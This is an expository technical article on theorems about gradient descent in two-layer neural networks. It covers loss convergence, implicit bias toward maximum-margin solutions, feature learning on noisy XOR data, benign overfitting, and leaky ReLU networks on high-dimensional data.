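# Peter Bartlett, Spencer Frei and Niladri Chatterji on implicit bias and feature learning in two-layer networks

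## The shared setting, and how gradient descent drives the logistic loss to zero

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. Networks often have more weights than there are examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. These settings can behave quite differently on new inputs. Between 2020 and 2023, Peter Bartlett, of UC Berkeley and Google, worked with Niladri Chatterji, Spencer Frei and others to prove theorems about which settings training reaches in networks with only two layers.

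Such a network takes an input x with d coordinates and computes

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a_mφ(w_m·x).

Each of the m terms is a hidden unit. Its input weights w_j determine which inputs it responds to, and its output weight a_j determines how that response contributes to the output. The activation φ makes the function nonlinear. The common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z). The leaky ReLU, max(γz, z) with γ between 0 and 1, keeps a positive slope when z is negative. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label, +1 or −1. In most of these papers, only the input weights change during training.

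Training lowers the average, over n examples, of the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), where y is the example's label. The example's margin is y f(x), which is positive when the prediction matches the label and larger when the example lies further on the correct side. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient flow is its limit for infinitely small steps, and is easier to analyse. A network interpolates when it fits every training example, including any with wrong labels. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some interpolating solutions rather than others, without any explicit penalty.

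In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, the weights stay so close to their random starting values that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. In feature learning, by contrast, training substantially changes what the hidden units respond to.

The series begins with *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-Layer Networks?* (Chatterji, Long and Bartlett, 2021), first posted in December 2020. In 2022 Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett wrote one paper on feature learning from XOR data with noisy labels and another on networks that fit wrong labels harmlessly. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi, Bartlett, Nathan Srebro and Wei Hu, October 2022) describes the solutions that leaky ReLU networks reach. Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro wrote a paper on robustness in 2023. Chatterji is not an author of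 either of the last two papers.

### Why a fixed width defeats the NTK argument

The 2020 paper is about when gradient descent drives the training loss to zero. The logistic loss is positive at every finite output, so the average loss can be near zero only if every example has a very large margin. For inputs of length 1 and output weights of ±1, the output cannot exceed √m‖W‖, where W is the matrix of input weights and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The loss can therefore approach zero only if the weights grow without limit.

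NTK arguments replace the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights, which is accurate only near those weights. A typical NTK result for the logistic loss guarantees a loss of ε for a network whose width is polynomial in 1/ε, because a wider network can reach a given loss with a smaller change in its weights. For a fixed width, the guarantee stops at some positive loss. To drive the loss to zero, Chatterji and colleagues needed an argument that still holds when the weights move arbitrarily far from where they started.

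Their network has trainable biases and output weights fixed at +1 for half the units and −1 for the other half. Its activation is a "Huberized" ReLU, which rounds off the ReLU's corner. It equals zero for negative z, z²/(2h) for z between 0 and h, and z − h/2 for z above h. They set h = 2/m, so the rounded part shrinks as the network widens.

Theorem 1 applies to networks of any width and to any data set of n ≥ 2 unit-length inputs. If the average training loss L starts below 1/n^(1+C), where C is an absolute constant, then under a suitable step-size schedule L falls at least as fast as 1/t in the number of steps t. The result holds however the weights reached that initial loss.

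### The proof of Theorem 1

The proof relies on the fact that the ReLU's slope at z, multiplied by z, equals its value at z. Scaling all the input weights W (which include the biases, by a standard trick) by a small factor therefore scales the output by the same factor. Once the network classifies the examples correctly, scaling up W raises every margin and lowers the loss, so the negative gradient must point partly along W. Rounding the ReLU's corner introduces an error of at most h/2 per unit in the equality, so with h = 2/m the total error over m units is at most 1.

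How strong is this alignment? An example with a small loss ℓ has a margin of about log(1/ℓ) and enters the gradient with a weight of about ℓ, so it contributes roughly ℓ log(1/ℓ). For a given average loss, the least favourable case is a single example carrying all of it. That case costs a term of size log n, and the threshold on L exists to make log n small beside log(1/L). What remains is the central inequality of the paper:

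‖∇L‖ ≥ 5L log(1/L) / (6‖W‖).

The threshold is very strict. Chatterji and colleagues leave C unspecified, but their final chain of inequalities, as written, needs a C of about 20 to hold for every n ≥ 2. With 128 examples, the starting loss would then have to be below 10⁻⁴⁴.

A large gradient at one point does not guarantee that a step of finite length lowers the loss, since the slope could change along the way. The rounded corner limits this change by keeping the curvature of the loss below a bound of 5mL/2, which shrinks with the loss. If the step size α satisfies αL ≤ 1/(15m), each step lowers the loss by at least (5/6)α‖∇L‖². The shrinking bound also allows longer steps, and in the theorem's schedule α can grow in proportion to log²(1/L).

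The lower bound on the gradient has ‖W‖ in its denominator, so the argument would also stall if the weights grew quickly while the loss barely moved. The paper calls this wasted weight, and proves by induction that the ratio log²(1/L)/‖W‖ never drops below its starting value. A step lengthens W by at most α‖∇L‖ and lowers the loss by an amount proportional to α‖∇L‖². This keeps the ratio from falling whenever ‖∇L‖ is at least 3L log(1/L)/(5‖W‖), and the central inequality gives a stronger bound, with 5/6 in place of 3/5.

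Each step therefore lowers the loss L by at least cL², for a constant c, so the loss after t steps is at most 1/(ct). The loss converges to zero at any width, but not at the same speed, because c depends on the width as well as on the initial loss and weights.

### One step from random weights

Theorem 1 applies only once the loss is very low, and Theorem 2 gives a case in which training provably reaches such a loss. In this case, the data fall into four clusters of nearly equal size, two for each label. All inputs have length 1, each cluster is tight, and the centres of clusters with opposite labels have an inner product below a small constant. One example is XOR data, which have positive clusters at two opposite corners of a square and negative clusters at the other two, so no linear classifier can separate them.

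From small random Gaussian weights, a single gradient step brings the loss below exp(−c′m^(1/2−β)) with high probability, where c′ is a positive constant and β is any chosen number between 0 and 1/2. Since this bound is exponentially small in a power of the width, a width that is a fixed power of log(nd/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure, is enough to bring the loss below the threshold of Theorem 1. After that step, the loss falls at the 1/t rate. An earlier NTK analysis by Li and Liang, under similar but weaker clustering assumptions, required polynomially many steps to reach a loss only polynomially small in the width.

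At the start, each example activates about half of the hidden units. About half of these active units have an output weight that matches the example's label and half have the opposite one, so their contributions nearly cancel. The first step strengthens the response of the matching units and weakens that of the others. Examples in the same cluster contribute to this change and examples with the opposite label counteract it, but the first effect is larger, by a ratio of about 3 to 2 in the proof's bounds. Summed over all units, the resulting surplus gives each example a margin of order α₀m, where α₀ is the size of the first step.

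In this step, each unit's response to an input changes by at most α₀, which in the theorem's scaling is smaller than its typical random response at initialization. The loss drops because many small changes in the same direction add up. The later work on noisy XOR data covers how individual units come to respond mainly to one cluster.

Chatterji and colleagues checked the behaviour on small synthetic problems. They drew 128 examples in two dimensions from four Gaussian clusters in an XOR arrangement, used 100 hidden units per class, and ran 100 steps of gradient descent, repeating the procedure five times. The loss fell roughly in line with the upper bounds. They then moved the two positive clusters to either side of a negative one, which they call the "shoulders" layout. The loss again scaled roughly as the bounds suggest, even though neighbouring centres with opposite labels now had an inner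 product of about 0.71 and so lacked the separation that Theorem 2 assumes. They also did ten more runs on the shoulders data, five with the rounded ReLU and five with the standard one. The standard ReLU sometimes overshot slightly, but its loss curves had the same general shape. The experiments measured only training loss, so they don't show how well the networks generalize.

In February 2021, Chatterji, Long and Bartlett extended their earlier result to deep networks in *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Interpolate Using Deep Networks*. They train every layer of a network with H hidden layers, and allow other smooth variants of the ReLU, such as a scaled version of Swish. With a small constant step size, the loss again falls like 1/t once it is below 1/n^(1+24H). To show that training reaches that point from random weights, they use an NTK analysis, which assumes that the network's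 gradients at initialization already separate the two classes. The NTK analysis is sound for this stage because the loss only has to fall to a fixed positive value, and the alignment argument covers the rest of training.

### The direction in which the weights grow

If the weights grow without bound, we can still study their direction, which alone determines every prediction of a homogeneous network. A network with trained weights θ is homogeneous if, for some fixed k, multiplying θ by any positive number c multiplies the output by c^k. Two-layer ReLU and leaky ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous, with k = 1 when only the input weights are trained and k = 2 when both layers are. Rescaling θ in this way changes the margins but not the sign of the output, so a fair comparison of margins divides them by ‖θ‖^k.

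Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied what happens to this normalized margin after the network has fitted its data. Under gradient flow a smoothed version of it never decreases. They also connected the limit to the maximum-margin problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Every limit point of the direction θ/‖θ‖ is the direction of a KKT point of this problem, a θ that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. Such a θ is a weighted sum of the gradients of the examples' margins, with nonnegative weights that are zero for any example whose margin is not exactly 1.

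This left open whether the direction settles at all. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled that out for homogeneous networks built from standard layers by proving that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length. Frei and colleagues state the combined theorem for ReLU and leaky ReLU networks. If the average loss under gradient flow ever falls below log(2)/n, then the loss tends to zero, the weights tend to infinity, and their direction converges to that of a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem. Below that threshold, every example has a loss below log 2, so the network classifies every training example correctly. Frei and colleagues use the KKT conditions to work out what the solutions look like on high-dimensional data.

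The theorem does not guarantee the largest margin, because the optimization problem for a nonlinear network is not convex and a KKT point need not be even a local optimum. Convergence is also slow, because the norm of the weights grows only like (log t)^(1/k) and the margin improves slowly with it. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits at a constant learning rate, the normalized margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs and still rising. A schedule that raised the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs.

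This solution also differs from the NTK solution. Ji and Telgarsky trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units and a squared ReLU activation on simple synthetic data. Its predictions kept changing after it had classified every example correctly, and they did not come close to those of the corresponding NTK's maximum-margin predictor, even at that width.

### Smoothed activations, large steps and other optimizers

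The direction theorem does not cover the rounded ReLU used in the 2020 paper. A network with this activation is not homogeneous, because scaling the weights can move a unit's input from the curved part of the function to the straight part. Chatterji and colleagues left for future work the task of showing that gradient descent maximizes the margin for such networks. Bartlett returned to the problem with another group.

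Cai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks*, require only that the network deviate from homogeneity by a bounded amount, and their examples include the Huberized ReLU. With the logistic loss and any constant step size, once the loss is below a threshold that depends on the step size, it decreases at every later step. Once it is below both half that threshold and a constant divided by n, it falls at a rate of 1/t, and the normalized margin increases almost monotonically. Requiring the loss to be below a constant divided by n is a far weaker condition than requiring it to be below 1/n^(1+C). The paper does not prove that the direction converges.

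Large step sizes usually make the loss oscillate at first. Cai and colleagues prove that this phase ends if the data are linearly separable and the activation's slope is bounded away from zero. With a well-chosen large step size, gradient descent reaches a loss of order 1/T² after T steps, while on some separable data sets any run whose loss never rises cannot beat order 1/T. Their experiments show the same two phases on the four-point XOR problem, which the separability assumption excludes.

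The following year Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), again with Bartlett, covered deep networks in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, including ones with residual connections, under the exponential loss exp(−y f(x)). Starting from a sufficiently small loss, gradient flow raises the normalized margin and converges in direction. Under an extra smoothness condition, the limit is a KKT point of a maximum-margin problem for the homogeneous network that the original resembles when its weights are very large. The condition requires this homogeneous network to have a continuous gradient. A two-layer network of rounded ReLUs fails this condition because, at large scale, it becomes an ordinary ReLU network, whose gradient is discontinuous. For the 2020 network, the growing margin is therefore proven, as is convergence in direction under gradient flow with the exponential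 loss, but the KKT property does not follow from either paper.

In *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026) fully work out one tiny case of training an ordinary ReLU network with large steps on data that no linear classifier can separate. The data are the points −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1, and the network has two ReLU units that share a weight and a bias. For suitable starting points and constant step sizes, including some too large for the classical stability condition, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction, which puts the decision boundary at |x| = ½, halfway between the classes. From some starting points, a large enough step makes the loss spike and then become exponentially small within five updates. Other starting points lead gradient descent into a region where both units are inactive on all three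 examples, and it stays there.

All of this concerns plain gradient descent, whereas practitioners mostly train large models with Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that Adam favours a different margin, which measures the weights by their largest entry. The proof assumes a rapidly decaying learning rate and a direction that converges. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, November 2026) finds that with a constant learning rate and k above 2, Adam maximizes no fixed margin in deep linear networks, and the final direction varies with the starting weights. In two-layer networks, with k equal to 1 or 2, constant-rate Adam still favours the largest-entry margin, provided that the gradients converge to a direction in which no coordinate is zero.

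## How hidden units learn the features of XOR data with noisy labels

The 2020 paper proves that the training loss falls, but it doesn't track what each hidden unit learns to respond to. *Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023; first released in February 2022) tracks each unit on XOR data in which some labels are wrong. Its main finding is that random initial weights give most units a weak correlation with a useful direction by chance, and that a single step of gradient descent can make this correlation strong.

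### The data and the theorem

XOR cluster data fall into four equally likely clusters centred at μ1, −μ1, μ2 and −μ2, where μ1 and μ2 are orthogonal vectors of length 1. The first two clusters have the label +1, and the other two have the label −1. Each example is its cluster's centre plus random noise with variance σ² in every direction. The noise can follow any log-concave distribution (one whose density has a concave logarithm), such as a Gaussian. An adversary then flips a fraction η of the labels, possibly more often in some regions than in others.

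The network has ReLU units without biases, and its fixed output weights are half +1/√m and half −1/√m. With C standing for a large constant, the assumptions that matter most are these:

- The clusters are tight, with σ² at most 1/(C²d). The noise in an example then has a length of about σ√d, which is small next to the distance between centres.
- The noise rate η is at most 1/C.
- The starting weights are Gaussian with variance at most 1/(C⁴md). They can be as small as one likes, but not zero.
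- The step size α lies between 1/(2√C) and 1/√C, which makes the first step much larger than the starting weights.

The width m need only exceed a constant times log(1/δ), where δ sets the allowed probability of failure, and d and n need only grow logarithmically with the other quantities.

Theorem 3.1 shows that after 1 + 1/(4α) steps, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the network outputs the true label for every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Its test error, measured against noisy labels, is at most η + C√(log(1/δ)/n). A classifier that always gave the true label would have an error of η, so the network's excess error vanishes as n grows.

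Frei and colleagues prove that the hidden layer's response to each training example changes, relative to its starting size, by at least 1/(Cω√(md)), where ω is the standard deviation of the starting weights. This is feature learning in a strong sense, because the relative change grows without limit as ω shrinks, whereas in the NTK regime it would stay small. Daniely and Malach had earlier tracked individual units on a related problem, but with unlimited examples and no label noise.

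### From a faint correlation to a strong one

Four ReLU units are enough to classify the clean data:

|μ1·x| − |μ2·x| = φ(μ1·x) + φ(−μ1·x) − φ(μ2·x) − φ(−μ2·x).

The proof shows that training produces an approximate version of this classifier, with many units in each of the four roles. Units with positive output weights turn towards μ1 or −μ1, and units with negative output weights turn towards μ2 or −μ2. The starting weights determine which of the two directions each unit takes.

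The correlation between a unit with weight vector w and a cluster centre is the cosine of the angle between w and the centre. In d dimensions, a random direction has a correlation of order 1/√d with any fixed vector. Suppose a positive unit's correlation with μ1 happens to be positive and of this order. Its response to an example from the μ1 cluster is w·μ1 plus the effect of the noise, which is also of order ‖w‖/√d or smaller. The unit therefore activates on clearly more than half of the μ1 cluster, though not all of it, and on clearly less than half of the opposite cluster at −μ1. It activates on at least n/C₂ more clean examples from the μ1 cluster than from the opposite one, for some constant C₂.

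The first gradient step exploits this difference. All outputs start near zero, where the logistic loss has a slope of size ½, so every example that activates the unit pulls on it with nearly equal force. The unit's input weights move by

(αa/2n) [(N(μ1) − N(−μ1)) μ1 + (N(μ2) − N(−μ2)) μ2]

plus small errors. Here a is the output weight, and N(ν) is the sum of the labels of those examples in the cluster at ν that activate the unit. Mislabelled examples count against the true label, but when η is small they cannot cancel a surplus of n/C₂. The movement along μ1 is then a constant fraction of αa. The whole weight vector has a length of at most 2αa after the step, because the starting weights were so small, and so its correlation with μ1 is now at least 1/(16C₂), whatever the dimension. The unit activates on every training example in the μ1 cluster and on none in the −μ1 cluster. In the one-step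 result of 2020, by contrast, the first step changed each unit by less than its typical starting response.

Frei and colleagues call this state neuron alignment and show by example that it does not guarantee a good classifier. Suppose half of the positive units point along μ1 + 100μ2 and the other half along −μ1 − 100μ2, while the negative units point along μ2 and −μ2. Every unit separates its own pair of clusters, as alignment requires. But the network behaves like |(μ1 + 100μ2)·x| − |μ2·x|, which equals 99 at x = μ2, so it gives the label +1 to a cluster whose label is −1. For the network to classify well, the positive units must also be nearly orthogonal to μ2, and the negative units to μ1.

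Each later step adds at least a fixed multiple of αa to an aligned positive unit along μ1, because the unit activates on the whole μ1 cluster and most of that cluster has the right label. If the unit's μ2 component grows beyond αa in either direction, the unit activates on all of one μ2 cluster, where most labels are −1, and none of the other, so the next step pushes the component back. A step can move this component by at most 2αa, so it never exceeds 3αa. After 1/(4α) steps, the μ1 component has grown to a constant multiple of a, while the μ2 component is still of order αa. This is why α must be small in absolute terms as well as large compared with the starting weights.

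The argument covers all but a tiny fraction of the units, and a bound on the total size of the weights limits how much the rest can affect the network's output. The same bound and the margin on clean examples together guarantee low test error by a standard generalization argument.

The proof requires stopping training early. While the network's outputs are small, every example has a similar influence, so the correctly labelled majority outweighs the mislabelled minority. Later, examples that the network already fits have small loss slopes, whereas those whose labels disagree with its predictions keep slopes of at least ½, so the mislabelled minority gains influence.

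The constants are far from practical. As written, the proof requires more than 10²³ hidden units, guarantees a margin of only about 8 × 10⁻⁶, and gives a test-error bound below 1 only when n is above roughly 2 × 10¹¹. The theorem is valuable for its mechanism, which can be followed with numbers of ordinary size.

### A worked example

This illustration uses Gaussian clusters with d = 10,000 and σ = 0.005, which is noisier than the theorem allows. The example unit has a positive output weight a and negligible starting weights that have a correlation of 0.01 with both μ1 and μ2. The training set is large, equally divided among the clusters, and free of label noise.

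Relative to the length of w, the unit's response to an example from the μ1 cluster has mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.005. It is positive whenever the noise is above minus two standard deviations, which is true of about 97.7% of the cluster. Only 2.3% of the −μ1 cluster activates the unit. Since each cluster holds a quarter of the data, the first step adds

(αa/2) × ¼ × (0.977 − 0.023) ≈ 0.119αa

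along μ1. The same percentages hold for the μ2 clusters, but their labels are −1, so the step adds −0.119αa along μ2. The weight vector is now nearly proportional to μ1 − μ2, and its correlation with μ1 has risen from 0.01 to about 0.7.

The unit now activates on the whole of the μ1 cluster and the whole of the −μ2 cluster. In the second step, the μ1 cluster adds 0.125αa along μ1. The −μ2 cluster, with its label of −1, adds 0.125αa along μ2, which nearly cancels the component left by the first step. The outputs stay so small up to the stopping time that the loss slopes hardly change, and the pattern continues:

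| Steps taken | Component along μ1 (in units of αa) | Component along μ2 (in units of αa) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | −0.119 |
| 2 | 0.244 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.369 | −0.119 |
| 4 | 0.494 | 0.006 |

The example also shows why one step is not enough. Suppose every unit starts with correlations of ±0.01, with all combinations of signs equally common. After the first step, a quarter of the units are positive and respond to μ1, and another quarter are negative and respond to it equally strongly. Their contributions cancel, so the output at μ1 is zero. After the second step, the positive units respond to μ1 about forty times as strongly as the negative ones, so the network classifies the centre correctly.

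Randomly flipping 15% of the labels would multiply each movement by about 0.7 without changing its direction, since 85% of the examples pull one way and 15% the other.

### Experiments, and training past the stopping point

Frei and colleagues first trained a network of 500 units on 5,000 examples in two dimensions, with Gaussian clusters of variance 1/50 and 15% of the labels flipped. After 3,000 steps the decision boundary was simple, and the network gave every example its true label, including the mislabelled ones. This matches the theorem's conclusion but hardly tests its mechanism, because in two dimensions a random unit already correlates strongly with the cluster centres, and training needs to amplify that correlation very little. Training also ran much longer than in the theorem, where it would end after six steps at the step size used, 0.05.

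A second experiment trained a network of 400 units until it fitted the flipped labels, which again made up 15% of the total. The step size was 0.1 and the clusters had variance 1/d^1.2. When n was much larger than d, test accuracy fell as the network began to fit the flipped labels. When d was much larger than n, accuracy stayed at 85%, the best possible with this much noise, even after the network had fitted every label. Theorem 3.1 covers neither outcome, and because its assumptions allow both kinds of data, a theory of what happens after interpolation has to treat them separately.

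Xu, Wang and colleagues, including Frei, supplied such a theory for the high-dimensional case in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (2023). Their clusters have noise of variance 1 in every direction, and d is at least a large constant times n²‖μ‖², where ‖μ‖ is the length of the centres. The noise in each example is therefore more than n times as long as the centre, whereas in the 2022 setting it is shorter than the centre. A small constant fraction of the labels is wrong.

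In this setting, a single step is enough for the network to fit every training label, including the wrong ones, but its test accuracy is close to 50%. This happens because of a cancellation like the one in the worked example. For a given set of activated examples, the first step moves positive units in some direction v and negative units in the direction −v. Together they contribute φ(v·x) − φ(−v·x), which equals v·x. The network is therefore close to a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of all the examples, each multiplied by its label. This classifier fits the training data because the examples are nearly orthogonal, so each example's inner product with itself outweighs its inner products with all the others. It does poorly on new data because each class lies on opposite sides of the origin, and no linear classifier can beat guessing on data arranged this way.

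Over the next steps, the positive units that initially favoured μ1 grow steadily in that direction. The μ1 component of the negative units grows more slowly, by a factor of order √(log n / n). Between about n^0.01 and √n steps, the network still fits all the wrong labels, but its error against true labels is almost zero. Researchers call such a delayed jump from memorization to generalization grokking. Xu and colleagues saw it in 100 simulated runs, and a smaller step size delayed both the fitting and the generalization. They were the first to prove that a neural network classifier can fit wrong labels harmlessly when the data are not linearly separable. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett had already shown the same result for linearly separable clusters.

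The guarantee ends at √n steps because the proof requires the slope of the loss to stay nearly equal across all examples, so it doesn't establish the final result of training. There is also no such theorem for the low-dimensional case, where the experiment showed that overfitting is harmful.

### XOR when the clusters are not tight

In the 2022 theorem, the number of examples needed hardly depends on the dimension because the clusters are tight. A harder and more common version of the problem draws each of the d coordinates of x as +1 or −1 at random and sets y = −x₁x₂. The four combinations of the first two coordinates again act as cluster centres, but the remaining d − 2 coordinates are noise of the same size as the signal coordinates. NTK methods need on the order of d² examples for this version.

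Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needs only about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, to learn XOR from noiseless labels. The algorithm computes each step from a fresh random batch of examples and trains both layers at once.

Training still amplifies the useful component, but one step is no longer enough. Flipping the signs of an input's first two coordinates gives another input with the same label. If both inputs activate a unit, their effects on its weights in the plane of those coordinates cancel. A pair changes those weights only when the first two coordinates determine whether the unit activates, and the share of such pairs is proportional to the unit's existing component in the plane. The useful component therefore grows in proportion to its own size, while the harmful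 one shrinks. Starting from a correlation of order 1/√d, the useful component becomes dominant after on the order of log(d)/η′ steps, where η′ is the step size.

Training both layers becomes important in the second phase. A unit with a strong useful component acquires a larger output weight, which makes its input weights grow faster, and this in turn increases the output weight. These units grow exponentially and eventually outweigh the rest, even if they began as a small fraction. If the output weights were fixed at equal size, the other units could grow at a comparable linear rate, and Glasgow's proof would fail. Frei and colleagues could keep the output weights fixed because nearly all of their units become aligned in the first step.

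The d² requirement of kernel methods also appears in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2026). Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar train a network in the NTK regime on a sequence of XOR cluster tasks and bound how much it forgets, using slightly more than d² examples per task.

Both the cluster data and the ±1 data leave a gap between the classes. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, removed this gap by drawing x from a standard Gaussian and labelling it by the sign of −x₁x₂, so that many inputs lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary. Individual units grow at different rates in this setting, and the proof tracks four blocks of units, one for each direction, whose total strengths stay nearly equal. About d examples are again enough, up to logarithmic factors. With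 high probability, the trained network correctly classifies an input whose first two coordinates both exceed a fixed threshold in absolute value. The bound on the average loss is much weaker, of order 1/√(log log d), which falls by only about 30% when d rises from a million to 10¹⁰⁰.

Label noise also reduces accuracy more when no gap separates the classes. In Braun and Imaizumi's experiments, flipping just 5% of the labels markedly reduced test performance even though it only slightly distorted the learned boundary, probably because without a gap even a small shift misclassifies the inputs next to the boundary. The networks in the 2022 experiments may therefore have tolerated 15% noise in good part because of the empty space between the clusters.

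### A shortcut next to the XOR signal

In all of these settings, the XOR pattern is the only information about the label. Real data often contain an easier cue that usually agrees with the label, such as the background of a photograph. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) added such a cue to Glasgow's problem in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their version, the third coordinate of x equals the label except in a fraction λ of cases, and λ must shrink faster than 1/log d.

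The network then learns the shortcut instead of the XOR features. Even with enough examples to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent, its accuracy tends to 100% on inputs where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% where it disagrees. Average accuracy is still high because the shortcut rarely disagrees with the label. The shortcut dominates because it is linear. Its component grows exponentially and soon gives most examples large margins. The slope of the loss on those examples then becomes too small to drive the growth of the XOR component.

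When λ is a constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns XOR but also keeps the shortcut, with separate groups of units for each.

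## Leaky ReLU networks on high-dimensional data: simple solutions and harmless overfitting

In the 2022 experiments on XOR data, networks fitted every flipped label and still classified new examples as well as possible when d was much larger than n. In October 2022, Frei and colleagues worked out which solutions training reaches on such high-dimensional data. They studied leaky ReLU networks with output weights fixed at ±1/√m. These networks can represent very complicated functions, but gradient flow always leads to one with a linear decision boundary.

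### A unique solution with a linear boundary

The theorem requires the training examples to be nearly orthogonal. If they all have length r, the condition is

|x_i·x_j| ≤ γ³r²/(3n) for every pair of different examples,

and unequal lengths make it stricter. Random vectors in enough dimensions satisfy it. For standard Gaussian inputs, the squared lengths are close to d, while the largest inner product is of order √(d log n). For a fixed γ, the condition therefore holds with high probability once d exceeds a constant times n² log n. That constant is large. With γ = 0.5, a set of 100 Gaussian examples needs roughly 100 million dimensions.

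By the direction theorem, gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem. Theorem 3.2 of the October 2022 paper shows that on nearly orthogonal data every KKT point has the following properties:

- It is the global optimum, and there is no other KKT point.
- Every training example has a margin of exactly 1.
- All units with positive output weights have the same input weights v, and all units with negative output weights have the same input weights u. The weight matrix W therefore has rank at most 2.
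- The sign of f(x) is the sign of z·x, where z = (m₊v − m₋u)/√m, and m₊ and m₋ are the numbers of positive and negative units.
- The linear classifier z has a margin of at least (κ + γ)/2 times the best possible for a linear classifier, where κ is the square root of the smaller of m₊ and m₋ divided by the larger.

With equal numbers of positive and negative units and γ = 0.5, the last property guarantees 75% of the best margin. Frei and colleagues also prove that gradient flow from any starting weights reaches the loss level the direction theorem requires, so the initialization does not affect the final direction.

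### Why every example has a positive multiplier

At a KKT point, the input weights of unit j are

w_j = a_j Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij x_i,

where s_ij is the slope of the activation when unit j receives example i, and λ_i is the example's nonnegative weight, or multiplier, in the KKT conditions. The main step of the proof is to show that every λ_i is strictly positive.

The first half of the argument bounds the multipliers λ_i from above. An example's own term in the formula raises its margin through every unit, because the leaky ReLU's slope is never below γ. The other examples can lower that margin only through their inner products with this example, which are tiny. If the largest multiplier were too big, its example would have a margin above 1, but an example with a positive multiplier must have a margin of exactly 1. So every λ_i is below 3/(2γ²r²) when all examples have length r.

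If some example had a multiplier of zero, its margin would come entirely from its inner products with the other examples. Because their multipliers are below the upper bound, these contributions are too small to add up to 1. The same reasoning shows that every λ_i is above 1/(2r²).

The other properties follow from these bounds. Since each multiplier is positive, each margin is exactly 1. An example's own term determines the sign of each unit's response to it, so positive units respond positively to examples labelled +1 and negatively to those labelled −1. All positive units therefore have the same slopes on the training data, so the formula gives them the same weights. With the slopes fixed, the maximum-margin problem is convex and has a single solution.

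The boundary is linear because f(x) always has the same sign as z·x. If v·x and u·x are both positive, f(x) equals z·x. If both are negative, f(x) equals γz·x. If they have opposite signs, both f(x) and z·x take the sign of v·x. Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson had earlier derived a linear boundary by assuming that the units come to agree, which Frei and colleagues prove.

### Two points worked by hand

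Take the point x1 = (r, 0) with label +1 and the point x2 = (0, r) with label −1, and let half of the m units be positive. By symmetry, both points have the same multiplier λ. The formula for the weights gives

v = (λr/√m)(1, −γ) and u = (λr/√m)(−γ, 1).

At x1, each positive unit outputs λr²/√m, and each negative unit outputs −γ²λr²/√m. Multiplying by the output weights and adding up the m/2 units of each kind gives

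f(x1) = (λr²/2)(1 + γ²).

This margin must equal 1, so λ = 2/(r²(1 + γ²)). For γ = 0.5, λ is 1.6/r², well inside the theorem's range of 0.5/r² to 6/r². The vector z is then (1.2/r)(1, −1), so the boundary is the line where the two coordinates are equal. Here z points in exactly the best direction, but in general it may not. Frei and colleagues give a three-point example in which it is slightly off.

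The network is still nonlinear, although its decision boundary is linear. Its output is 1 at x1 but −0.8 at −x1, where a linear function would give −1.

The example also shows why the leak matters. With γ = 0, the ordinary ReLU, the positive units can point along x1 and the negative ones along x2, but some units can instead have zero weights. As long as one unit of each sign is active, the weights still form a KKT point after rescaling. These points have different norms, so most are not optimal. Even at the best one, the output is zero wherever both coordinates are negative, so the boundary is no longer a line. This fits the conjecture of Frei and colleagues that some of the theorem's properties, such as the linear boundary, may fail for activations without a leak.

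### Gradient descent with finite steps

Theorem 3.2 describes the limit of infinitely long training with infinitely small steps. For ordinary gradient descent, Frei and colleagues prove a weaker result about the stable rank of W, which is the squared Frobenius norm of W divided by its squared spectral norm. They use a smoothed leaky ReLU, the logistic loss, small random starting weights and a slightly different near-orthogonality condition. The stable rank is initially of order min(m, d). From the first step onward, it stays below a constant that does not depend on m, d or n. The training loss falls at least as fast as a constant divided by √t.

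One step is enough because the starting weights are tiny and, as in the proof for tight XOR clusters, all examples begin with nearly the same loss slope. The weights of unit j therefore move by roughly (αa_j/2n) Σ_i y_i s_ij x_i. The activation slopes s_ij vary from unit to unit, but they all lie between γ and 1, so every unit's weights end up strongly correlated, positively or negatively, with the same vector Σ_i y_i x_i. This gives the weight matrix a low stable rank.

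However, the constant in the proof is very large. For examples of equal length and γ = 0.1, it is about 26 million, so the bound is informative only for networks with more units than that. Experiments would have to show whether the effect appears in networks of ordinary size.

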